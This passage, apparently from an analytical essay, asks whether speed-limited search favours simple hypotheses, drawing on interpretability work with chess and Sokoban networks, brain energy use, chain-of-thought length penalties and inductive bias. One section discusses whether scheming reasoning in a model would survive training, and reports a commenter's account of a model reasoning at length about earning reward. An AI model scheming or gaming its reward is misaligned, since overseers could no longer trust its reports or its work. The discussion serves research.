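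Researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that a neural network solved and a weaker version did not. The best line in each had at least three moves: the player's first, the opponent's reply and the player's next. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal values for one square from the altered run into the original. In the tenth layer, copying the values for the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 13 per cent. The most influential of the 61 other squares would have turned 50 per cent into about 37. The researchers could also use a simple formula to predict the third move from the internal values with 92 per cent accuracy.

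The network seems to carry information backwards from the later move to the earlier one. Jenner and colleagues found one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its type, that links the two landing squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing it was enough to cut a 50 per cent chance of the right move to 18 per cent or less. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

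This is some evidence against Vendrov's view that about 50 steps are too few for search, though he objected to comparing many candidates, and the network may compare only a few. The network's training also matters, because the external search program spent many passes on each position and the network learned to predict which moves that program would examine most. Training thus compressed the results of a slow search, and some of its method, into one pass.

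A network doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same network would make if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move appeared in a middle layer but wasn't the final answer. These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. In 87 per cent of them the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from its late preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had missed. So this preference had overridden the look-ahead. Someone who tests only a network's answers could mistake such a preference for the criterion of its inner search.

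### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push may make a level impossible to solve. Several groups have studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in simulator. Before each move, it runs three layers three times, for a total of nine layers in sequence. It keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue a plan from one move to the next, as a model with a chain of thought can.

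Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple formulas to read from a network's internal values which way it would later push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for five moves, the routes became more accurate. They also built two sets of 200 levels, in which every level had a short route and a long one, and altered the internal values to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81 per cent. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 4 to 34 per cent.

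The network's parameters show how it builds these routes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found groups of internal values that each stand for movement in one direction. The network starts short paths at the boxes and at the targets and extends both, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can grow. Where paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other. Wiping the memory of the 59 groups that store paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 groups.

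Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of network earlier, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and concluded with low confidence that it does not perform search. They required search to involve several plans, an evaluation of each and a choice of the best, and they could not find values attached to rival plans. Under the broader definition used here, which includes constructing candidates, what the network does counts as search.

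The criterion the network uses to choose a path is also partly visible. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the parameters that extend a path straight ahead are larger than those that turn it, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Between two routes of equal length, the one with fewer turns has the shorter description, so the trained planner has a small preference for simplicity. But because the routes are equally long, this doesn't show that the planner would choose a simpler route over one with fewer moves.

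Language models also plan within a pass. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal values of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote a rhyming couplet. Before beginning the second line, the model represented "rabbit" internally as a rhyme for "grab it" (Time, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*). When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. It apparently prepared an ending first and then wrote towards it. But a rhyme takes very little computation to check, so the example isn't evidence about slow theories.

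### Whether hard thinking costs the brain more

A forward pass uses the same amount of computation whatever the values of its parameters, so it limits how much computation a network can do without penalizing it for using more within that limit. The comparison in the numbered argument is with a brain that natural selection shaped under limits on energy, and it is natural to suppose that every thought uses extra energy.

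The evidence mostly points the other way. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. The neurologists Marcus Raichle and Debra Gusnard noted in 2002 that a demanding task changes this very little. Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, in *The metabolic costs of cognition* (2025), estimate that the brain uses about 5 per cent more energy during effortful thinking than at rest, which is about one extra watt. Eight hours of hard thinking would then use about 29,000 extra joules, or 7 kilocalories, while an adult eats 2,000 or more kilocalories in a day.

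The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that firing uses so much energy that perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in the cortex can be highly active at once. This is a cap, like the limit on computation in a forward pass. Within it, a brain uses nearly as much energy on daydreaming as on physics. So at the scale of a single thought, the limits on brains and forward passes are more similar than discussions of energy suggest.

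Thinking does take time that people could use for other things. A physicist who calculates all afternoon can't also cook or look after her children, and Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of mental effort reflects what else the same mental capacities could be used for. But an hour spent calculating with a slow theory takes no more time from her other activities than an hour spent searching for a faster one. How much people give up in order to think also varies between people and periods. Someone whom a university pays to think about particles gives up much less, and can use slow theories more easily than a farmer could at harvest.

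### A real price on computation

The Sokoban agent lost 0.1 points for every move, and gained 1 for each box it placed and 10 for finishing a level. Despite the penalty for each move, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five moves. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and improved faster while it circled. Forcing it to stand still for six moves at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

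The researchers then trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps they spent on delay stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. Most of the circling was therefore a way to get more time to compute.

The penalty on computation does seem to limit how much the agent thinks. Six extra moves of thinking raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 per cent. If these are percentage points, the gain is worth about half a point per level, counting the rewards for one more box and for finishing, while the six moves lose 0.6 points. An agent that already circles when it most needs to would therefore gain nothing by circling on every level. The penalty made this network selective about thinking, but the network still used extra moves to find a better plan.

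Developers of reasoning models can set a similar price on the length of a chain of thought. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one version in 2025 with its model Kimi k1.5. In training, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer receives a bonus of

0.5 − (its length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length).

The shortest answer gains half a point and the longest loses half a point. A wrong answer can lose points for its length but never gain any. The developers introduced the penalty gradually because applying it from the start slowed learning.

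A penalty on length first removes text that the answer doesn't need. In 2025, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a model to keep to a requested length and found less checking and self-correction in its short answers than in its long ones. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a chain of thought can't be shortened indefinitely if the problem can't be solved in a fixed number of forward passes. Once the chain contains only steps that depend on earlier steps, cutting it further lowers accuracy.

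A penalty on length can also change the method. Suppose a model has to count the numbers up to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It could go through them one by one, which is easy to describe but takes thousands of tokens. Or it could count the multiples of 3, add the multiples of 5, and subtract those it has counted twice:

333 + 200 − 66 = 467

This method takes a little more knowledge but only a few tokens, so the penalty favours it. Here the penalty applies to the model's search itself, because it counts the tokens the model uses to choose a method as well as those it uses to carry it out. This is about as close to inheritance as a simple length penalty can come.

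The result reverses if the model can write a program and have another computer run it. A loop that tests every number up to 1,000 takes one or two lines, and the penalty applies to writing those lines but not to running the thousand tests. For a problem too complicated for a neat formula, the penalty would favour a short program that runs for an hour over a long one that finishes in a second. A penalty meant to favour fast computation would then favour short descriptions instead. The model would be in the same position as Vendrov's programmer, or a physicist with a computer on her desk. Developers who want a speed bias in such systems would have to penalise the computer's running time too.

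### Whether speed costs matter for reasoning models

Whether extra computation matters also depends on how well training detects it. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 essay, suggests that training probably doesn't detect small differences. The essay discusses DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned by trial and error to solve problems with long chains of thought. The essay quotes Carlsmith's estimate that scheming might take up 0.1 per cent of a network's computation, and tentatively suggests that this amount doesn't matter for models of this kind.

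The essay's first prediction is about an experiment that takes a model that opens each chain of thought with a short passage of scheming and trains it about as much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, with a mild penalty on length. The essay gives a 75 per cent chance that the scheming would survive, because the model has far more room than it needs and the training method, GRPO, explores poorly. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

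Moonshot's formula shows how both reasons could operate. Suppose the answers to a problem range from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, a spread of 8,000, and one of them contains 50 tokens of scheming. Those tokens lower its score by 50 ÷ 8,000, or about 0.006 points, when a correct answer is worth one point. If every answer in the group opens with the same 50 tokens, the differences in length stay the same and the passage has no effect on the scores. It is penalised only once the model happens to leave it out of some answers. After that, a small but consistent penalty could add up over many thousands of problems, so the outcome would depend on how long training lasts. The essay proposes this experiment but does not run it, so its 75 per cent is a forecast.

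The essay's reasons for comfort are different. It argues that training by trial and error adds only a few megabytes of information to what a model has learned from human text, so the model's reasoning stays close to how people reason on paper. It also argues that habits from short answers should carry over to long chains of thought, because the same parameters produce both. These arguments lowered its estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25 to about 15 per cent for the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. Its other predictions are mostly about these habits. For example, it gives an 80 per cent chance that one could rewrite a current model's reasoning in plain language about every thousand serial steps and lose little performance.

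If the essay is right, ordinary training of reasoning models selects only weakly for speed, and premise 4 of the numbered argument would hold only if developers added a much stronger penalty for slowness. Human text would have more influence on what these models prefer, including any preference for short theories they learn from it.

A commenter who had studied an OpenAI model disputed the essay's account of current systems. The commenter wrote that during training the model reasoned at great length about what would earn reward, in many settings, and that its reasoning became harder to read. The essay's author replied that the quoted examples came from settings designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The commenter answered that some of the tests gave the model no goal or role, and thought R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals yet. The commenter meant these observations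 to counter the essay's optimism, but they fit its view of speed, because the reasoning about reward used tokens and training had not removed it. That reasoning may have survived, though, because it helped the model's score more than the extra tokens hurt it.

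## How natural selection and gradient descent shape thinking

A penalty on the length of a chain of thought changes the same parameters that produce the reasoning. Natural selection acted on human thought much less directly. It changed how common certain genes were, those genes guided how brains grow and the rules by which they learn, and a physicist's ideas then formed over a lifetime of learning. If physicists favour short theories over ones that are quick to use because selection acted so indirectly, a network whose reasoning is trained more directly may not develop the same preference.

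### From genes to theories, and from errors to parameters

Suppose a gene variant makes people slightly better at finding compact rules, and its carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring on average. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1 per cent each generation. The variant takes about 920 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, or about 18,000 years at 20 years per generation. Modern physics is about 400 years old, and in that time the carriers' share would rise from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. So if selection shaped physicists' taste in theories, it did so almost entirely before modern physics existed, through abilities that were useful for something else.

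The feedback is also very coarse. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business and learning only whether the business goes bankrupt, which gives the owner one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions. The essay quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who pointed out that selection cannot adjust an organism's behaviour to its particular situation. Selection can only favour genes whose effects were good on average over many lives.

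Gradient descent gets a much finer signal than natural selection. If raising a parameter by one unit raises some intermediate value by 3, and raising that value by one unit raises the error by 0.5, then raising the parameter by one unit raises the error by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 along this path. The training program adds up these products over every path from the parameter to the output, so one batch of examples gives each parameter in a trillion-parameter network its own correction. Pope argues that this kind of access gives better control than trial and error, even if the people who run the training have no idea how the network works inside.

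### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which gives the genome a capacity of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, works out how much information it would take to list them. Picking one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so the whole list needs

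10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and genes also have to build the rest of the body. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold a full table of its neural connections. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

Zador concludes that in large brains the genes must specify rules for wiring, and rules can be short. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. If 10 million bits of the genome were free for wiring the cortex, they could list only about 270,000 connections, fewer than three in every billion. A learning rule such as "strengthen the connection between neurons that fire together" would use a tiny part of that space and apply to every synapse. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence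 of Intelligence* (2024) therefore holds that evolution favours compact programs for growing a brain, including programs that leave experience to refine the connections.

Zador is more cautious, writing that the bottleneck may select for generic rules of wiring and learning. Most of his paper is about how much animals can do with little learning. For example, a colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. He also notes that genome size varies widely. One lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so a small genome may be an advantage that selection kept. Even the lungfish's genome would be about 15,000 times too small for the full list.

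The first premise of the inference from human science covers only limits on energy and time. The genomic bottleneck adds a strong bias towards short descriptions to the process that built the brain. If people's preference for short theories comes from this bias, human science is an example of one simplicity bias leading to another, rather than of a speed bias leading to a taste for simplicity.

That explanation is incomplete, because the genome bottleneck limits only the description of the learner. What the learner picks up can fill all 100 trillion synapses. "Remember every case, and copy whatever worked in the most similar one" is a short learning rule, and a creature that followed it would not need simple theories. So a short genome can equally well specify a searcher that favors compact laws or one that favors long lists of examples.

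Genes also couldn't easily encode a liking for particular theories. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the genome can't make people afraid of death by wiring fear to the concept of death, because each brain learns that concept for itself and stores it in an unpredictable place. The same would hold for a concept like "theory with few equations". Genes can still act through general settings, such as how rewarding it feels to notice a pattern. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing the brain's inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. A general pleasure in patterns would fit within those thousands of lines.

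### Networks grown from an artificial genome

Researchers have imitated the bottleneck by having a small network generate the connections of a larger one. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, gave the small network (the "genome") the labels of two neurons, and it returned the strength of the connection between them. Their aim was to minimise

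error before any learning + γ × size of the genome

where γ sets how much error a smaller genome is worth. In practice they fixed the size and minimised the error, so the genome was under a cap and paid no price for using all the space it had.

The researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the genome to the resulting connections, used it to generate a new large network, and repeated the process. For a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the genome 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The generated network got 94 per cent right without any training of its own. An ordinary network got 98 per cent after training, and one with random connections got 10 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, performance fell to chance, so the arrangement of the connections mattered, not just the mix of strong and weak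 ones. On small colour photographs, a network generated with 92-fold compression got 76 per cent before training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network.

The compressed genome sometimes preserved general features while losing task-specific ones. A network that starts from connections trained on photographs learns to read house numbers faster. Starting from a genome with 92 times fewer numbers worked as well as copying all the connections. When the researchers carried over only the first layer, the compressed version did better, reaching 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. But a genome fitted to handwritten digits did not help with pictures of clothing. In a simulation of a running cheetah, networks that started from random connections often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, while those that started from a genome with 4.9-fold compression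 ran normally. The networks from the genome also adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a network that grows by adding copies of a module. One task was to report the parity of up to the last 40 bits of a stream. With 80 neurons per module, this network has 243,200 connections between modules. The small network that generated them had orders of magnitude fewer trainable parameters, and that number hardly grew as the task got harder. The generated connections repeated much the same pattern from one pair of modules to the next, whereas directly trained connections had nothing in common across successive pairs. In networks with fewer than 60 neurons per module, the generated connections were also more robust to random disturbance. The researchers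 tested the method only on this task and one similar test of short-term memory.

These results support the claim in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which reviews such methods, that compression helps a network to generalise. They give less support to the idea that a bottleneck favours compact *learning procedures*. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed the starting connections but not the learning rule. The compressed networks started further ahead but, to the researchers' surprise, learned no faster than others. The genome in their experiment also took in what each large network had learned during its life. Real genes can't do this, and the researchers compare it to Lamarck's discredited theory that parents pass on acquired traits.

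An ordinary network faces no such limit. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, and developers can copy them all without loss. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov mentions that a bottleneck could arise if developers trained a model across many distant computers, because slow connections might force them to compress what the computers sent each other. However, the code that defines a training run would fit easily into the space of a genome. If the genome corresponds to this code, brains and networks both come from short learning procedures, and the bottleneck is less of a difference between them than it first seems.

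### Pope's argument about lifetimes and culture

Pope's essay against comparisons with evolution, which also appeared as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, gives figures for the gap between evolution and thought. It argues against a forecast that an AI system's abilities will at some point become much more general very quickly, and that the methods that had kept it safe will stop working, much as human abilities quickly went far beyond anything that genes had built in. The essay doesn't discuss whether a searcher favours simple or fast answers.

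Pope assumes conservatively that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about

2 × 20 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.2 billion

updates for each single step of evolution. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans found a way round this by passing on part of what they learn through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survives, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Human abilities therefore shot up once culture could accumulate, without any sudden improvement in the brain.

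Developers do not train AI systems this way. Pope writes that to repeat the human case, they would have to build an inner learner whose goals leave out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. This would also waste computing power. One method that did train a network to prepare it for later learning used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer one. Later work removed nearly all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

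The number of updates matters for the inference from human science because it shows how little selection could do about any particular habit of thought. During a billion updates, a brain can develop preferences that never affect how many children its owner has. The loss of learning at death also matters, because it forces people to teach, and teaching creates the transmission bottleneck, which favours short theories. Neither point depends on capabilities rising suddenly. Pope's figure for the speed of culture isn't relevant to the inference, since how fast a community gathers knowledge doesn't determine which theories it prefers.

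Pope also concludes more broadly that once we understand why something happened in evolution and know that AI development lacks the cause, we have no reason to cite evolution at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one development in human history can't make evolution irrelevant to everything else. He asked readers to imagine that civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, that its gains had been steady, and that humans had consciously tried to spread their genes. He thought it would be crazy for that not to change anyone's expectations about AI, so what did happen must count as evidence too.

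Pope's answer, in a long comment on the same essay, uses probabilities. Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability if false)

Pope thinks that culture was enough to cause the sudden rise of human abilities, so the rise was almost certain whether or not optimisation processes in general produce sudden rises. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, and the human case barely changes the odds that they do.

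The same calculation applies to simple theories. The hypothesis is that hurried searchers in general favour short answers. Suppose that physicists would prefer compact laws with a probability of 0.9 if this is true and 0.8 if it is false, since teaching or an inborn pleasure in patterns could also produce the preference. Even odds then become 0.9 to 0.8, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to about 53 per cent. Mowshowitz is right that the evidence must count for something here. If physicists had preferred long tables to laws, we would have taken that as evidence that brains pass on their bias towards speed, so their actual preference must be some evidence against it. That evidence is weak, though, if other causes would have produced the preference anyway.

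Pope also argues in the comment that an analogy should model the causes in both cases, use the human outcome to learn about any cause they share, and then work out what that cause does in AI. One shared cause would be that a search with limited time finds short answers first. Levin search already shows this mathematically, so human science adds little to that argument, but it could show that the effect survives in a real mind, with habits, rewards and memories that the mathematics leaves out.

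The comment raises another difficulty for the inference. Pope uses "inner optimizer" to mean the learning process that evolution built into the brain, and the closest thing to it in AI is the training process, including gradient descent and the data. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and evolution corresponds roughly to the researchers who choose the network's design. Pope considers human learning a better guide to AI than evolution is, while calling that a low bar. The human example would then have to start from how practice changes a brain. Practice does make people faster at what they repeat, as when children memorize multiplication tables. Mathematicians who memorized those tables still look for short sets of axioms, so the example still holds, but its speed bias now comes from practice rather than natural selection.

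### Whether gradients can change what the search favours

Genes don't record the theories a brain comes up with, and the values a network computes for an input are discarded after it processes that input. Natural selection and gradient descent therefore preserve only the searcher. They can influence future theories and plans only by changing how the searcher finds and ranks them.

Gradient descent can change the ranking if the output varies smoothly with it. For example, if the search is a few steps of gradient descent, each step is a smooth calculation, so training can pass corrections back through all of them, as a commenter on Vendrov's essay pointed out.

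A toy model shows which way the corrections would push. Suppose that an inner search gives each candidate a score,

score = fit − λ × length − μ × steps

and mixes the candidates' answers, with each candidate's share in proportion to e^score. The layers of a transformer that combine information from earlier text form their mixtures in much this way. Here λ is how heavily the search penalises length, and μ is how heavily it penalises running time. Take the network's error to be the average of the candidates' errors, counted by their shares. Raising μ slightly moves influence from slow candidates to fast ones, and the algebra gives

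change in error per unit of μ = −covariance(steps, error)

The covariance is positive when slower candidates tend to have larger errors, so training then raises the penalty on running time. Training lowers the penalty when slower candidates tend to have smaller errors, and leaves it unchanged when speed is unrelated to accuracy.

Suppose two candidates have equal shares. The fast one takes 10 steps and has an error of 0.3, and the slow one takes 40 steps and has an error of 0.1. The covariance is −1.5, so training lowers μ and the search favours the slow candidate more. If developers add a penalty of κ for every step the chosen candidate runs, this adds −κ × variance(steps) to the formula, where the variance is 225. Training then raises μ once κ is above 1.5 ÷ 225, or about 0.0067. At that threshold, the penalty for the slow candidate's 30 extra steps is 0.2, which equals the reduction in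 error.

So inheritance can happen if the training signal includes the computation needed to run a candidate and the gradient reaches the ranking. The toy model starts with the candidates already found, so it leaves out the effort of finding them. That effort is what makes it hard to get a fast searcher to look for fast candidates.

Ordinary training does not penalize running time, since every forward pass takes equally long. Vendrov wrote in reply to a reader that gradient descent does select for parameters with a small norm, a measure of their overall size. Developers often strengthen this pressure with a direct penalty on large parameters. The pressure might lead to a network leaving some layers unused, because a layer whose parameters are all zero passes its input on unchanged. But it applies to the parameters that carry out the search, and it is the same whether the search returns a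 fast candidate or a slow one.

A cap could still produce something like a speed bias. Suppose three candidates take 10, 40 and 80 steps and the network can run only 50. The first two have an error of 0.2, and the third can't finish and has an error of 1. The covariance is now positive, so training raises μ. The search then also favours the 10-step candidate over the 40-step one, though they are equally accurate. A network with a more precise criterion would reject only candidates that can't finish. Which criterion a network learns probably depends on how often its training problems bring it close to the limit.

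The penalty on length follows the same formula, with length in place of steps. Many candidates may fit the examples seen so far, but the error depends on the examples that come next. If the data mostly follow short rules, longer candidates will be wrong more often, and training will make the search penalise length. An inner search can therefore learn to prefer simple answers directly from its errors, whether or not training is biased towards speed. Natural selection may have produced the same preference much more slowly, by favouring people whose learning led to better predictions. If so, training's more direct use of errors would make the preference stronger.

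Slow thinking must sometimes have made our ancestors miss a meal or die, so natural selection did penalize it, but only through its average effect over whole lives. Ordinary training adjusts a network's habits of thought directly, without penalizing slowness. If developers added a penalty for running time, training could correct slow thinking directly. The human example would then be a poor guide, because no human brain ever received a separate correction for each slow idea.

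The gradient may not reach the ranking. If the search takes the candidate with the highest score, a tiny change in μ usually leaves the winner the same, so the calculated effect on the error is zero. Training can then improve the winner's answer but gives no guidance about the ranking. Written reasoning raises a similar problem because the model picks definite tokens. Developers can get around it with methods like GRPO, which reinforce whole answers. On average this pushes the ranking in the direction the covariance gives, but the estimate from eight or sixteen answers is noisy, and one reward may have to cover 10,000 tokens. In this respect, training a model to reason is a little closer to evolution than the training that comes before it.

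Training can also correct an error without changing the criterion the search uses to rank candidates. It may improve the heuristics that propose candidates, or build a shortcut that answers the common cases without a search. If the shortest candidate in the training problems is nearly always the fastest, a search that ranks by length and one that ranks by speed will nearly always give the same answers and get the same corrections. They can differ only on problems where the shortest candidate isn't the fastest, and the network may not face many of those until training is over.

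### Learning within a prompt and learning in a lifetime

A language model also learns while its parameters stay fixed. If a prompt contains several words with their translations into an invented language, the model can often translate a new word by following the pattern. Such learning is more like learning over a lifetime than a single forward pass is. In this comparison, gradient descent corresponds to evolution.

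| | A human lifetime | A text of 8,000 tokens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Updates by the inner learner | about 1.2 billion | at most 8,000, if each token counts as one |
| What the outer process receives | number of surviving offspring | an error for every token |
| What the outer process changes | how common each gene is | every parameter |
| What becomes of the learning | mostly lost, except through culture | lost, though the parameters may absorb the same content |

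By this count, a person learns for about 150,000 times as long as the model does before the outer process takes a step. With a text of 100,000 tokens, the factor is still 12,000. So learning within a prompt doesn't come close to the extreme imbalance that Pope describes.

The error signal matters at least as much. If the model uses an early example badly and so gets the 5,000th token wrong, the gradient passes back through the way it used that example. Training can therefore use a single mistake to adjust how the model learns from a prompt. A mistake that a person makes at thirty doesn't correct the genes that shaped how she learned at five, and natural selection can only make some learners slightly rarer.

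The gap widens after training. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a suggestion by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, to replace evolution with an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then stays away for 100,000 years. A deployed model that works on a research problem for days and keeps notes is in a similar position to those humans, though for a much shorter time. Its parameters don't change, and it may rank hypotheses of kinds that never came up in training. Developers can narrow the gap by training on tasks of the same length. But if they give one reward at the end of a ten-million-token task, that reward has to cover every hypothesis the model considered.

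## What trained networks prefer when a simple hypothesis is slow to compute

Researchers can give people and networks the same problem and compare their choices, which tells us more about networks than the history of physics can. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*. Participants saw ten dots, representing seeds from a single flower, and two shapes, representing flower beds. They had to choose the bed where the flower grew.

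Suppose one bed is a point, the other is a line, and the centre of the dots is exactly halfway between the point and the middle of the line. The two beds are then equally far from the centre of the dots. But a flower in the line-shaped bed could have grown anywhere along it, and everywhere else on the line is further from the dots than the middle is. With the measurements used in the experiment, the dots are about 0.70 times as probable under the line as under the point, which favours the point by about 1.4 to 1. This penalty on flexible explanations comes from averaging over everything they allow, and doesn't require a separate preference for simple shapes.

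The researchers tested four such penalties on 202 people, each of whom judged 500 screens with one pair of shapes. They estimated how much weight people gave each penalty, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 is the ideal weight. They then told another 201 people to choose the shape closest to the centre of the dots, a task in which the penalties only cause mistakes.

| Penalty | Weight when asked for the source | Weight when asked for the nearest shape |
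|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality (a line against a point) | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary (the best-fitting place is the end of a line) | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume (a long line against a short one) | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness (how a curve bends around the dots) | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People therefore kept much the same preferences when the instructions made them unhelpful, but networks did not. The researchers trained 50 networks to find the source and 50 to find the nearest shape. Each network had a fixed, ready-made part for recognising images and further layers that learned from 250,000 practice trials. The networks trained to find the source weighted the penalties almost ideally and were more accurate than people. Those trained to find the nearest shape gave all four penalties a weight close to zero.

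Piasini and colleagues conclude that people inherently prefer simplicity when they interpret uncertain information, whereas these networks acquired the preference only when training rewarded it. The people had little chance to learn it during the experiment, because they got feedback only after every hundred trials, and applying the penalties correctly would have gained them only about five more right answers out of 500. But they had decades of experience with noisy evidence, while the networks had practised only one task. A network with equally varied training might also keep its habits when the instructions change, so the experiment doesn't show that networks in general lack the preference.

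The journal eLife published the study with its reviews in December 2025, before any revision. One reviewer noted that the study used only four pairs of shapes, and wasn't sure that being sensitive to a penalty is the same as preferring simpler shapes. The researchers answered that two of the penalties vary continuously with the position of the dots, and that people chose the simpler shape more often when both shapes were equally far away.

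The weights may also be uneven because, as Piasini and colleagues suggest, people give more weight to whatever is easier to compute. It is easy to see that a point has fewer dimensions than a line, whereas calculating volume generally means adding up every possibility a shape allows. When a reviewer asked for a test of this idea, the researchers agreed that it deserved a separate study, but added that volume may be easy to judge here because it depends only on the length of a line. If the suggestion is right, a speed bias helps determine which kinds of simplicity people notice.

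### The bias of training and the bias of the trained network

Many researchers have found that training favours simple functions, but this is not evidence about what a trained network will favour. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor?*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones can list such a network's output for every combination. There are 2^128 of these strings, or about 3 × 10^38.

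The researchers set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function came out. They measured the complexity of each function by how far a standard compression method could shorten its string. The probability of a function had an upper limit of roughly

2^(−a × complexity + b)

where a and b are constants, so complex functions were exponentially less likely. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported this pattern in similar networks.

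Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by using larger random starting values, which make complex functions more likely in networks built from a certain kind of unit. They trained networks with the stronger and the weaker bias on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. When the function to be learned was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes. Even in those networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so with a slightly weaker bias, most of the functions the networks produce are complex. A later version of the paper appeared in Nature Communications as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

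This bias affects which function training produces. When the trained network infers something from evidence, it may have a different bias, or none. For example, "choose the nearest shape" is a short rule, so a training process that favours simple functions should find it easily, but a network that follows this rule gives no advantage to simple shapes. Piasini and colleagues also distinguish the complexity of the function a network computes from the complexity of the hypotheses it compares.

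The two measures of complexity also leave out running time. Mingard and colleagues compressed the list of outputs, which doesn't depend on how many steps produced them. Every setting of the parameters also took the same time to run.

### What networks infer from examples in a prompt

A language model that learns a pattern from a prompt is closer to the physicist choosing a theory. Its parameters stay fixed, and it has to settle on a hypothesis while it processes the examples. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues argue in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) that ordinary training teaches models to favour simple hypotheses in this situation.

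Their argument uses a method of compression. A learner predicts each item in a list from the items before it, and the number of bits needed to record the list is

sum over items of −log₂(probability the learner gave to that item)

Suppose a learner has to predict a list of yes-or-no items that follow a rule. While it is guessing, it gives each answer a probability of one half and uses one bit per item, but once it has found the rule, it uses almost none. The whole list therefore takes about four bits if it finds the rule after four items, and about twenty if it finds the rule after twenty. Language models are trained to minimise exactly this total, so over many different lists, training favours models that find rules early, and simple rules usually take fewer examples to find.

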